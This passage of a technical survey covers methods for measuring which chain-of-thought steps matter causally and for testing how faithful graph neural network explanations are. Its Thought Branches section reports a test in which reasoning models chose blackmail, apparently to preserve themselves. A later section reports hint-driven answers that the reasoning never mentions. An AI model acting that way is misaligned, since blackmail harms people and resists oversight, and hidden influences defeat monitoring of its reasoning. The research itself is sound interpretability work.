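*Thought Anchors* estimates the importance of sentences in three ways. The experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, the researchers analysed one correct and one incorrect response.

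*Resampling* replaces a sentence and lets the model continue from there. For each sentence $S_i$, the model writes 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start with a newly sampled sentence $T_i$ in its place. The importance of $S_i$ is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

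Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ is the final answer with a replacement. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. If 80% of continuations reach the right answer with the original sentence and 40% with a replacement, and all the others give the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38.

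The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean much the same as the original, because they don't show what happens without the original. If only a few of the 100 replacements differ in meaning, the estimate is noisy.

Edges can be computed from the same continuations. The edge from $S_i$ to a later sentence is the probability that a sentence with that meaning appears when $S_i$ is present, minus the probability when a different sentence replaces $S_i$. In one problem about counting digits, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Edges can be negative, as when adding up all the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22.

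The *receiver heads* method uses attention instead. Each layer of the model has many attention heads, which select the earlier text to draw on. In some heads, attention from all later sentences concentrates on the same few earlier ones. *Thought Anchors* calls these receiver heads and treats the attention a sentence receives through them as a sign of its importance. Attention alone doesn't establish an effect, so the researchers also switched heads off. Without the top 512 of the 1,920 heads, ranked as receiver heads, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7%. Switching off the same number of other heads, matched by layer, lowered it to 37.3%. Receiver heads therefore matter more than other heads, but removing about a quarter of the model's heads greatly reduces accuracy in either case.

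*Attention suppression* stops all later text from attending to one sentence, in every layer, without changing any words. Its effect on a later sentence is the average change in the model's predictions for that sentence's words.

One case study asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero does not count. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling gives this sentence the highest importance in the response. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, misses sentence 13 because the useful calculation comes later. Attention suppression shows strong links from the doubt in sentence 12 to the result "19 bits" in sentence 43 and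 to the explanation of the discrepancy in sentence 66.

Resampling and receiver heads both give high scores to sentences that make plans or express uncertainty, and lower scores to calculations. Their scores differ for sentences that check earlier work, which receive a lot of attention but have less effect on the final answer. Agreement is weak at the level of individual sentences and pairs, with rank correlations of 0.20 between suppression and resampling, 0.22 between receiver heads and resampling, and 0.19 between receiver heads and suppression. These correlations are positive in nearly all responses, but a correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the other. Some of the correlation may come from distance, if sentences tend to affect their neighbours most under any measure.

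### AttriCoT: deleting one step at a time

Resampling takes a lot of computation. With 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences, explaining one response requires 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that generates no new text. AttriCoT divides the question and the response into units, such as sentences, then deletes one unit at a time and runs the model once over the remaining text. Each run gives the probabilities of all later units, so the number of runs grows with the number of units rather than the number of pairs of units.

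AttriCoT then fits a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe each unit in terms of the units before it:

$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

Here $y_t$ is a unit of the response and $x_s$ is a unit of the question. The left-hand side is the log probability of $y_t$, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words). The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if absent, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the weight of the edge from $y_\tau$ to $y_t$.

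By default, AttriCoT deletes each unit separately and puts no penalty on the coefficients, so the equations fit the measurements exactly and each coefficient equals the drop in log probability after deleting that unit. This is occlusion applied to text, and it has the same difficulty with redundant parts. If either of two derivations is enough for an answer, both get small coefficients, and the equation underestimates the effect of deleting them together. A version that also deletes some pairs of units requires more computation and improved the results only slightly.

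Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on five datasets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles, using responses from four reasoning models. They deleted the units that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measured how far the log probability of the later unit fell. AttriCoT did better than attention suppression in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. Its lead was usually between 9% and 21%, but at most 4% on the logic puzzles. The test suits AttriCoT well because both delete text and measure the same log probability.

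They also had language models rank the steps by importance. On an eight-billion-parameter model's responses to one set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 231. The best of these rankings scored 136, although it came from a much larger model. A language model's ranking is therefore a poor guide to which steps change these probabilities, even if it reflects the logic correctly.

### What the edges mean

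The methods change different things and hold different things fixed.

| Method | Change to step A | Text between A and B | Meaning of an edge from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | None | Original | A reader sees a relation between them |
| Resampling | A different sentence | Newly written | A changes the probability that B appears |
| Attention suppression | Later text can't attend to it | Original | A changes the predictions for B's words |
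| AttriCoT | Deletion | Original | A raises or lowers the log probability of B |

Suppose a plan to convert a number to decimal raises the probability that the model writes the decimal value from 40% to 80%. The model answers "19 bits" if and only if it has written that value. Resampling gives the edge from the plan to the answer a weight of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If we instead delete the plan but keep the rest of the text, the decimal value is still there, so the answer stays about as probable and the edge gets a weight near 0.

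Resampling measures the plan's total effect, including its effect on what the model writes next. The other two interventions come closer to measuring a direct effect. Suppression does not isolate it completely, because it also changes the model's internal states for the sentences in between, which can pass the change on. Sentences fewer than five apart have less text between them to carry an indirect effect, which may help explain why resampling and suppression agree better on them (the correlation rises to 0.34).

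### Does the intervention take the model off its usual path?

Deleting a sentence can leave a gap that the model would rarely encounter. If the next sentence is "Adding this to 57 gives 81" and the deletion removed the 24, the model's predictions may reflect the gap itself instead of the normal role of the missing step. Suppression creates a similar situation inside the model, which *Thought Anchors* acknowledges as a limitation. As a check, the paper points to agreement with resampling, which uses only text the model wrote, but this agreement is weak and so provides limited reassurance.

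*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection. The paper calls a change *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. Its test scenario leads some models to blackmail a person, apparently to preserve themselves. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other chains. For the on-policy ones, the same model generated sentences at the same point in the same chain, and a filter selected those with the intended meaning.

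The off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, while some of the on-policy ones eliminated it. Off-policy sentences still changed the plan in the next few words in 62–65% of cases, compared with 67% for on-policy ones. A handwritten doubt that fails to change the final decision is therefore not good evidence that doubt has no influence. However, a sentence that the model writes for a particular situation may also contain a more relevant reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being on-policy.

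Resampling a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can express it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the rest of the chain. They call the number of attempts this takes the idea's *resilience*. Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience, and removing them completely hardly changed the decision, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. Some of that effect is expected almost by definition, since a chain that never mentions sending a threat will seldom end with one.

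The more strictly we discard replacements that repeat an idea, the less typical the remaining chains of reasoning become. If 97 of 100 replacements repeat the original idea, the other three are sentences the model rarely writes at that point. Resampling reduces the problem of testing the model on unusual reasoning but does not eliminate it.

### Are the stated steps load-bearing?

All these methods treat a step as a piece of text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) combines text changes with activation patching, using questions with a known answer for each change.

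The questions contain invented names, so the model can't answer from memory. For example, a prompt might state that Grun's mentor is Tavok, that Tavok's town is Melid, and that Rusel's town is Poda. The question asks for the town of Grun's mentor. The model writes "Tavok" as step 1 and answers "Melid". In a second run, the prompt gives Rusel as Grun's mentor, so the model writes "Rusel" and answers "Poda".

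The researchers then copied the internal states at the word "Rusel" into the first run, where the model had written "Tavok". They counted the step as *load-bearing* only if the answer changed to "Poda". This is stricter than measuring whether accuracy drops, because random damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer.

The study used 250 questions that required two to six steps. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, gave 224 usable responses. The table shows how often each intervention produced the predicted answer.

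| Intervention | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step at layer 8 of 36 | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position at layer 8 | 11.3% |
| Patch the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Replace the word in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the answer usually depends on the stated steps. It is less certain how to interpret the gap between patching and editing. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two methods on the same steps and found 111 steps where only editing worked and 14 where only patching worked. They conclude that text editing overstates how often a step matters, by 11.4 percentage points on average and by about 20 points on the easiest questions.

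Patching may also miss real dependencies. The correct answer depends on the facts in the prompt, yet patching the relevant fact failed to detect this in 17% of cases. One possible reason is that patching at layer 8 leaves the original word's states intact in earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to them, while editing the word changes its states in every layer. The researchers argue that editing a step may change the answer only because the model rereads the altered text, but rereading a step is one way of using it. It may be safer to treat 76.9% and 88.2% as estimates from two imperfect methods than to treat the lower figure as correct.

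In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% of the stated steps were load-bearing by the patching test. The share fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones, but stayed between 75% and 79% in the larger model. The smaller model gave only 120 usable responses, and two models from the same family are too few to establish a trend with model size. The task is also much simpler than most mathematics or programming, where a model may have several ways to reach the same answer.

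### Attribution graphs inside the model

Patching a step shows that its internal states matter but not which calculation uses them. An *attribution graph* describes that calculation in more detail. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues built one for each step of a chain of thought.

They first replaced the multi-layer perceptron (the main non-linear part) of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a *transcoder*. A transcoder learns to imitate the perceptron using a large set of *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often work out what a feature responds to, such as multiplication. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens. Each edge represents one node's influence on another.

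In the simplest case, where an earlier feature $i$ directly affects a later feature $j$, the weight of the edge is

$$a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is the direction that it adds to the model's internal state, and $e_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ responds to. If $a_i$ = 2, $d_i$ = (1, 0.5) and $e_j$ = (3, −2), the weight is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Such an edge connects parts of one calculation, not two sentences. It also belongs to the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original.

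Zhao and colleagues used these graphs to detect incorrect steps. For each graph, they calculated summary statistics, such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations and the density of connections. They trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct. The table gives the AUROC, the percentage probability that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so random guessing would score 50.

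| Task | Attribution graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| School mathematics problems | 70.17 | 62.55 |

When errors are rare, even a classifier with a good AUROC can raise many false alarms. In the true-or-false task, only 0.2% of the steps were wrong, or 20 in 10,000. To catch 19 of those 20, the classifier would also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

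The classifier depended more on the graph's individual features, which are its nodes, than on the connections between them. On arithmetic, removing the statistics about features lowered the score to 88.31, while removing those about connections lowered it only to 90.89. The classifier also learned patterns specific to the task. When trained on arithmetic expressions, it scored only 57.04 on the school problems, although training on all three tasks together worked well.

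The researchers traced the cause of one error and corrected it. The model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to 0 and let the model continue, it calculated 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. This is good causal evidence about one mistake. They corrected another by strengthening a feature, but two cases don't show how often such repairs succeed.

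Finding an incorrect step is also different from finding an influential one. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models do not use most of their incorrect steps to derive the final answer. The models often correct a possible error within a few steps. A perfect error detector could therefore flag many steps that had no effect on the final answer.

### Tracing towards a concept

Attribution graphs usually explain why the model produced a particular next token, but a model can detect something that its output doesn't mention. For example, if a report quotes a toxic message and then continues neutrally, the next word might be "removed". A graph for that word would not necessarily show how the model detected that the message was toxic.

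*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* changes the target of the graph. It trains a linear probe, which gives a direction for a concept much as a CAV does, and traces the features that raise the score

$$S = \theta \cdot x$$

where $\theta$ is the concept's direction and $x$ the model's internal state at one token. An edge therefore represents influence on the way to detecting the concept, whether or not the model mentions it.

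The researchers compared this graph with the ordinary graph for the next token, using prompts about toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They then removed the features that appeared in one graph but not the other. The results for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, were:

| Removed features | Average toxicity score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 0% |
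| Only in the concept graph | 41.28 | 0% |
| Only in the token graph | 101.82 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.50 | 38% |

Many features that help the model detect toxicity are therefore unnecessary for choosing the next word. Some of this separation results from how the features were selected, since each exclusive set leaves out every feature in the other graph. The last row shows that the two calculations also share important features. For truthfulness, removing the features found only in the concept graph lowered the score from 41.87 to 29.84 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, the same removal barely affected the truthfulness score, so the separation does not hold for every concept and model.

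The graphs can also reveal problems with a probe. One feature appeared for 71 prompts that required reasoning and for none that required only memory. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so the probe for reasoning may partly detect the wording of the question. Unmatched counterexamples cause the same problem for CAVs.

These experiments traced concepts only in single prompts, but the same method could be applied to chains of thought. *Thought Anchors* trained a linear classifier to recognise types of sentence, including plans and expressions of uncertainty, from the model's internal states. A concept graph for "expresses uncertainty" could show which features are active when the model writes that an earlier result may be wrong.

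### When the text and the computation disagree

Lee and colleagues compared the links between steps in the text with the causal links that *Thought Anchors* measures, and found that the causal links do not reflect the structure of the text. Both kinds of link can still be correct, because a step can support a conclusion in the text even if the model can reach that conclusion without it. For example, a chain might state "5 × 4 = 20" and conclude "so the number has 20 bits". The conclusion follows from the calculation, so a reader would draw an edge between them. But if the model can recompute 5 × 4 while writing the conclusion, deleting the earlier sentence has little effect. Similarly, in the blackmail scenario, the models' reasoning included self-preservation as a reason, but their decisions were nearly the same without it.

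Something can also influence the answer without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times.

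The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. A chain that had reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably have had a similar effect, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the hint. The hint's effect is clearer in the model's use of the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction and appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. The hint had made the model less likely to reconsider. A graph of the chain's sentences would omit both the hint and the corrections the model never wrote.

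## How can one check that the highlighted nodes and edges are the right ones?

Suppose a saliency map highlights the nitro group in a molecule that a network classes as mutagenic. A chemist would find this explanation *plausible*, because nitro groups are a known cause of mutations. The explanation is *faithful* if the network used the nitro group to classify the molecule, but chemical knowledge isn't enough to determine whether it did. A faithful explanation can also look wrong to a chemist, for example if the network relies on the molecule's size.

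*PowerGraph* (2024) shows that an explanation can be faithful to a neural network and still miss the edges an expert would expect. It simulated failures in four power grids and trained neural networks to recognise the states that lead to a cascading blackout, in which the failure of one power line brings down others. The simulation records which lines fail, so an engineer would expect an explanation to highlight those lines. One method, GSAT, found them well on two grids, with a balanced accuracy of 0.9 and almost 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also tested faithfulness by removing the highlighted edges and checking whether the prediction changed. Saliency and integrated gradients did best on this test on three grids, but they highlighted none of the lines that failed.

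In the same test, removing the failed lines themselves had little effect on the predictions for one grid and essentially none for two others, so the networks must have recognised these blackouts mostly by other signs. The evidence is weak for the largest grid, where the comparison covered only 11 cases and every method's faithfulness was close to zero.

### Two tests and a combined score

The usual tests of faithfulness are called *fidelity*. One removes the highlighted part, and the other keeps only that part. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, define them as

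$$\mathrm{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,G \setminus S} = \hat{y}_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{fid}_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,S} = \hat{y}_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of predictions, $\hat{y}_i$ is the original prediction, $\hat{y}_i^{\,G \setminus S}$ is the prediction without the highlighted part $S$, and $\hat{y}_i^{\,S}$ is the prediction from $S$ alone. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. Each score is therefore the fraction of predictions that change. A high $\mathrm{fid}_+$ means that the highlighted parts are usually necessary, and a low $\mathrm{fid}_-$ means that they are usually sufficient.

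The *characterization score* combines the two as a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. With equal weights it is

$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{fid}_+\,(1-\mathrm{fid}_-)}{\mathrm{fid}_+ + (1-\mathrm{fid}_-)}$$

Suppose a network classifies ten molecules, five as toxic and five as harmless, and classifies any molecule without bonds as harmless. The table compares four ways of highlighting bonds.

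| Highlighted bonds | Predictions changed by removing them | Predictions changed by keeping only them | fid₊ | fid₋ | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Method B | 7 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Random bonds | 1 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| All bonds | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |

Methods A and B have similar combined scores, but the bonds A highlights are mostly sufficient for the prediction, while those B highlights are mostly necessary. It is therefore better to report both fidelity scores alongside the combined one. Highlighting the whole graph gets the best score, even though it doesn't show which parts matter.

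A correct explanation can also score 0. If we highlight only one of the two routes to Oliver Hardy's nationality, that route is sufficient but not necessary, so $\mathrm{fid}_+$ is 0, which makes the combined score 0. Highlighting both routes gives a score of 1.

Amara and colleagues also define a version that compares predictions with the true label instead of the network's original prediction. It suits people who want to understand the data, but we need the version above to find out what the network used. For example, the true risk might be "medium", and removing some edges might change the prediction from "low" to "high". The network's answer has changed, but the true-label version records no effect because both answers are wrong.

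A third choice is whether to count changed answers or measure changes in confidence. If the probability of "toxic" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer stays the same but the confidence drops by 0.3. Papers use the same name for both measures. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) also swaps the formulas for $\mathrm{fid}_+$ and $\mathrm{fid}_-$. With the swapped formulas, a perfect explanation would get a combined score of 0 instead of 1, so it is worth checking the definitions before comparing published numbers.

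### Graphs the network has never seen

Both tests give the network a damaged graph. If a network was trained only on whole molecules, removing a ring may change its prediction because the input is unlike its training data, even if the network did not use the ring.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tested how well fidelity measures the quality of explanations. It started from the known correct explanation and removed more and more of its edges, which should have lowered $\mathrm{fid}_+$ steadily but didn't on any of four datasets. On BA-2motifs, whose graphs contain either a house motif or a ring of five nodes, $\mathrm{fid}_+$ was highest when the explanation lacked half of the correct edges.

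The two motifs suggest how this could happen. Deleting the edge shared by the square and the roof turns a house into a ring of five nodes, which marks the other class. Deleting the entire house leaves a graph with no motif, which the network may assign to either class. A partial deletion can therefore flip more predictions than a complete one.

The proposed repair removes only a random fraction of the highlighted edges at a time and averages the effect over many draws. Similarly, the test for sufficiency keeps the highlighted edges and removes only a random fraction of the rest. The graphs stay closer to those in the training data, and the repaired scores followed the true order of the explanations much more closely. The repair requires many more runs of the network and adds another setting to choose. Small deletions can also miss redundant evidence, because the network can still use what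 remains.

A related test randomises features and leaves the graph's edges unchanged. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of GNNs, uses *RDT-fidelity*, which keeps the highlighted features and averages the prediction over possible values of the others. This avoids treating a feature value of zero as absence. However, it requires many samples, random features can combine into unrealistic nodes, and the test gives little information about which edges mattered.

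*GInX-Eval* (2023) removes the highlighted edges from the training graphs, trains the network further on these damaged graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar, and measures how much accuracy the network loses. By this test, many popular methods, including gradient-based ones, were no better than highlighting random edges. But training changes the network, so the test measures how much information the edges contain about the label, not whether the original network used them. If a molecule contains two signs of toxicity, the network can learn to use the second after losing the first, which makes the first look unimportant.

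In networks with attention, we can lower an edge's attention weight instead of deleting the edge. Suppose a node gives its three neighbours weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we halve the first. The weights then add up to 0.75, which never happens in normal use. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, but this increases the influence of the other two neighbours. A small reduction is less disruptive than deletion, but it measures how sensitive the output is to the edge more than whether the edge is necessary.

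### When the planted answer is wrong

Researchers can also test explanations on graphs built to have a known answer. They attach a motif, for example a house-shaped one, to a random graph, let the motif determine the label, and check whether explanations highlight it. This avoids running the network on damaged graphs, but it assumes that the network uses the whole motif.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) checked this assumption by giving a network parts of the house. The complete house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. If the network relies only on the triangle, a faithful explanation highlights three of the house's six edges. Its precision would be 100% but its recall only 50%, giving an F1 score of 0.67. An explanation that highlights the entire house would score 1 despite containing three unnecessary edges.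 The proposed remedy is to search for the smallest motif that works for the network being tested. This takes extra computation, and the search has to be repeated for every network.

Faber and colleagues identified five pitfalls of this kind in 2021 and designed three new benchmarks to avoid them, including the task with red and blue neighbours from the section on gradients. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists similar problems. A network may predict poorly and rely on something other than the correct explanation, and some planted motifs are so easy to find that trivial methods, such as picking a random edge, can recover them. The paper also tested eight explanation methods on a greater variety of graphs, and they did badly when the correct explanation was large.

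In GraphFramEx, Amara and colleagues found that *personalized PageRank* gave the best explanations on the common synthetic datasets, while gradient methods did better on real graphs with complex structure. PageRank scores edges by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the target node would cross them, without using the trained network. Easy motifs may explain this odd result, because when the node to be explained sits inside the planted motif, highlighting whatever is nearby is enough to find the motif.

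Known answers can still be useful. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared rankings of explanation methods on three datasets with known motifs and found that scores for necessity and sufficiency had a strong positive correlation with scores for finding the motif. The two kinds of test can therefore agree when the motif is the main clue to the label, but the power grids show that they don't agree on every task.

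### How many edges should the explanation keep?

Comparisons of fidelity also depend on the size of the explanations. Larger explanations tend to score better on both tests, because removing more edges usually changes more predictions and keeping more edges usually preserves more of them. BAGEL notes that the full input is also a faithful explanation.

Amara and colleagues argue that no explanation size is right in general, and compare methods by keeping the same number of top-scoring edges from each. This treats the methods equally, but one limit doesn't suit every graph. With a limit of three edges, no method can fully recover a six-edge house motif, and with a limit of 12, at least half of the highlighted edges lie outside it. Keeping a fixed percentage of edges instead makes explanations of large graphs too big to read. Testing several sizes takes more computation but shows whether a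 method's lead depends on the size chosen.

### From early comparisons to 2026

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compared explanation methods with random edge scores. Most methods beat the random scores, but some did worse on certain datasets. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), by Agarwal and colleagues, derived upper limits on how unfaithful, unstable or unfair an explanation can be, and checked them for nine methods, including random ones, on nine real datasets. These limits only rule out the worst cases, so a method with a lower limit isn't necessarily better in practice. BAGEL then combined fidelity with measures of size and stability, because an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

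*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark, compared gradient saliency with random edges more systematically. It used this one explanation method on eight networks and eight datasets. It scored each edge by adding the lengths of the gradients at its two end nodes, then took the top 10% of edges within two steps of the node being explained. It measured fidelity by changes in confidence. The table shows the *lift*, which is 100 times the difference between the characterization scores for saliency and random edges (saliency minus random).

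| Network | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | WikiCS | Computers | Photo | Amazon ratings | Tolokers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFT | 30.6 | 19.5 | 40.1 | 63.7 | 24.9 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 30.2 | 31 |
| GraphSAGE | 30.2 | 12.0 | 33.7 | 51.8 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 16.0 | 23.6 | 27 |
| GIT | 21.3 | 13.6 | 30.1 | 53.5 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 24 |
| GCN | 11.6 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 23.7 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 14 |
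| BGRL | 14.2 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 17.0 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 13 |
| GraphMAE | 12.8 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 25.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 11 |
| GAT | 11.2 | 3.4 | 18.4 | 25.8 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| UniGraph2 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 10 |

Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks, WikiCS links Wikipedia articles, and the next three datasets come from online shopping. The Tolokers task is to predict which users an online platform has banned.

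Saliency beat random edges on average in all 64 combinations, but often by very little. On WikiCS alone, the lift ranged from about 20 to 64. The smallest values support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that an explanation isn't faithful just because it can be calculated.

The differences between networks are harder to interpret. Suppose one network bases its prediction on a single edge out of ten, and another uses all ten equally. Even a perfect explanation of the second network could not beat random edges. A low lift can therefore mean either that saliency ranked the edges badly or that the edges differed little in importance. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, note that most evaluation frameworks compare several explanations of a single model, which makes it hard to compare explanations across models. Also scoring edges by occlusion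 would help by showing how much lift another ranking can achieve on each network.

The combined score can hide how removing the highlighted edges affects a model, as it does on Tolokers. In the benchmark's fairness tests, GFT, GAT and GraphMAE had almost the same accuracy on this dataset (78.1–78.2%) and the same accuracy on its best-connected nodes (72.13%). The three models probably gave nearly every user the more common answer. GFT still had a lift of 30.2 because removing the highlighted edges changed its confidence, but a test that counts changed answers would have found almost no effect. For BGRL, removing the highlighted edges raised the average confidence by 4.1 points, yet its lift was positive, possibly because the combined score can't go below 0, so nodes whose confidence rises don't cancel out the others.

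Lift also varied with the number of edges. On Cora, GraphSAGE's lift was 18.9 with the top 5% of edges and 39.1 with the top 20%. GCN's lift was slightly higher than GAT's at 5% and 10% but lower at 20%.

Guo and colleagues also removed the top 20% of atoms from molecules. GCN had the highest lift on Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, at 59.9, but its lift was only 2.6 on a set of molecules tested against HIV. BGRL's lift was 37.4 on Tox21 and 33.9 on the HIV set. A good result on one set of molecules is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another, even with the same network design and explanation method.

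*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested eight explanation methods on ten tasks, generating about two million explanations without relying on planted motifs. Many widely used methods were stable but "severely lacking pertinence", meaning that their explanations were often irrelevant to the prediction. Stability is therefore a weak reason to trust an explanation, since a method that always highlights the edges nearest the target is perfectly stable but may still be wrong.

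### Sanity checks

A random baseline checks whether an explanation is better than chance, but not whether it depends on what the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this for image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones and computing the explanation again. If the scores hardly change, they can't reflect anything the network learned.

PageRank fails this check, even though it came first on the synthetic datasets, because its scores depend only on the graph. Gradients can fail it in part. In a network that sums messages, a node with many routes to the target tends to have a large gradient whatever the weights are, because more terms contribute to it. A high correlation between the scores before and after randomising the weights would show that the map mostly reflects the shape of the graph.

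Passing is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong edges. A trained network may also have good reason to rely on nearby nodes, in which case some similarity is not a concern.

It is easy to confuse an explanation's stability when the method is rerun with its stability when the network is retrained. Running the method twice on the same network and graph should give much the same scores. If it doesn't, as Di Mauro and colleagues often found with GNNExplainer, at least one run describes that network poorly. If the scores change after retraining, both explanations can still be faithful, because the new network may use different edges. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, GFT's lift of 19.5 on CiteSeer had a standard deviation of 23.9 across five random seeds, so a single training run could easily have shown no lift.

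### A procedure for practitioners

The following order puts the cheaper checks first:

1. **Fix the test in advance.** Decide what removing an edge means for the task, and choose several sizes, such as 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges. Choosing the size after seeing the results makes it easy to favour one method.
2. **Run both fidelity tests.** Remove the highlighted edges, then keep only those edges. Report $\mathrm{fid}_+$ and $\mathrm{fid}_-$ separately as well as combined, and record both changed answers and changes in confidence. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, a function in a software library for GNNs, calculates both scores, and a companion function in PyTorch Geometric combines them with equal weights by default.
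3. **Compare with random edges.** Use the same number of edges and average over many draws. Scattered random edges damage a graph differently from a connected motif, so random connected subgraphs near the target make a stricter comparison. A ranking by distance from the target is another useful baseline.
4. **Randomise the weights.** Compute the explanation again with untrained weights and compare the two rankings.
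5. **Test a network whose algorithm is known.** The Bellman-Ford network that MINAR examined is one candidate. On the small road map, a correct explanation highlights s→a and a→t and passes both fidelity tests. A method that fails here is unlikely to be reliable on harder tasks, but one that succeeds may still fail on them.
6. **Repeat with different seeds.** First rerun the explanation method on the same network, then retrain the network and repeat the tests. Report the spread of each separately, because the first measures noise in the explanation and the second includes real differences between networks.

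If the two fidelity tests disagree, or the results depend heavily on size, the slower tests are worth the extra computation. Partial removal is better for questions about the trained network, while retraining is more useful for finding out which edges carry information about the label.

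## What breaks when a tool is moved to a different architecture?

A fidelity test applies to one trained network. An explanation method that did well on that network may do badly on one with a different architecture, often without any visible error. For example, almost every neural network has gradients, so a program can nearly always produce a saliency map, even when a score of zero no longer means that an edge is unimportant.

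### Three kinds of transfer

The weakest claim is that the *procedure* transfers, so we can repeat the same steps on the new model and refit everything. A stronger claim is that the *findings* transfer, so the new model uses the same concepts or does the same calculation. The strongest is that the *fitted object* transfers, so a CAV or circuit from the old model works unchanged in the new one.

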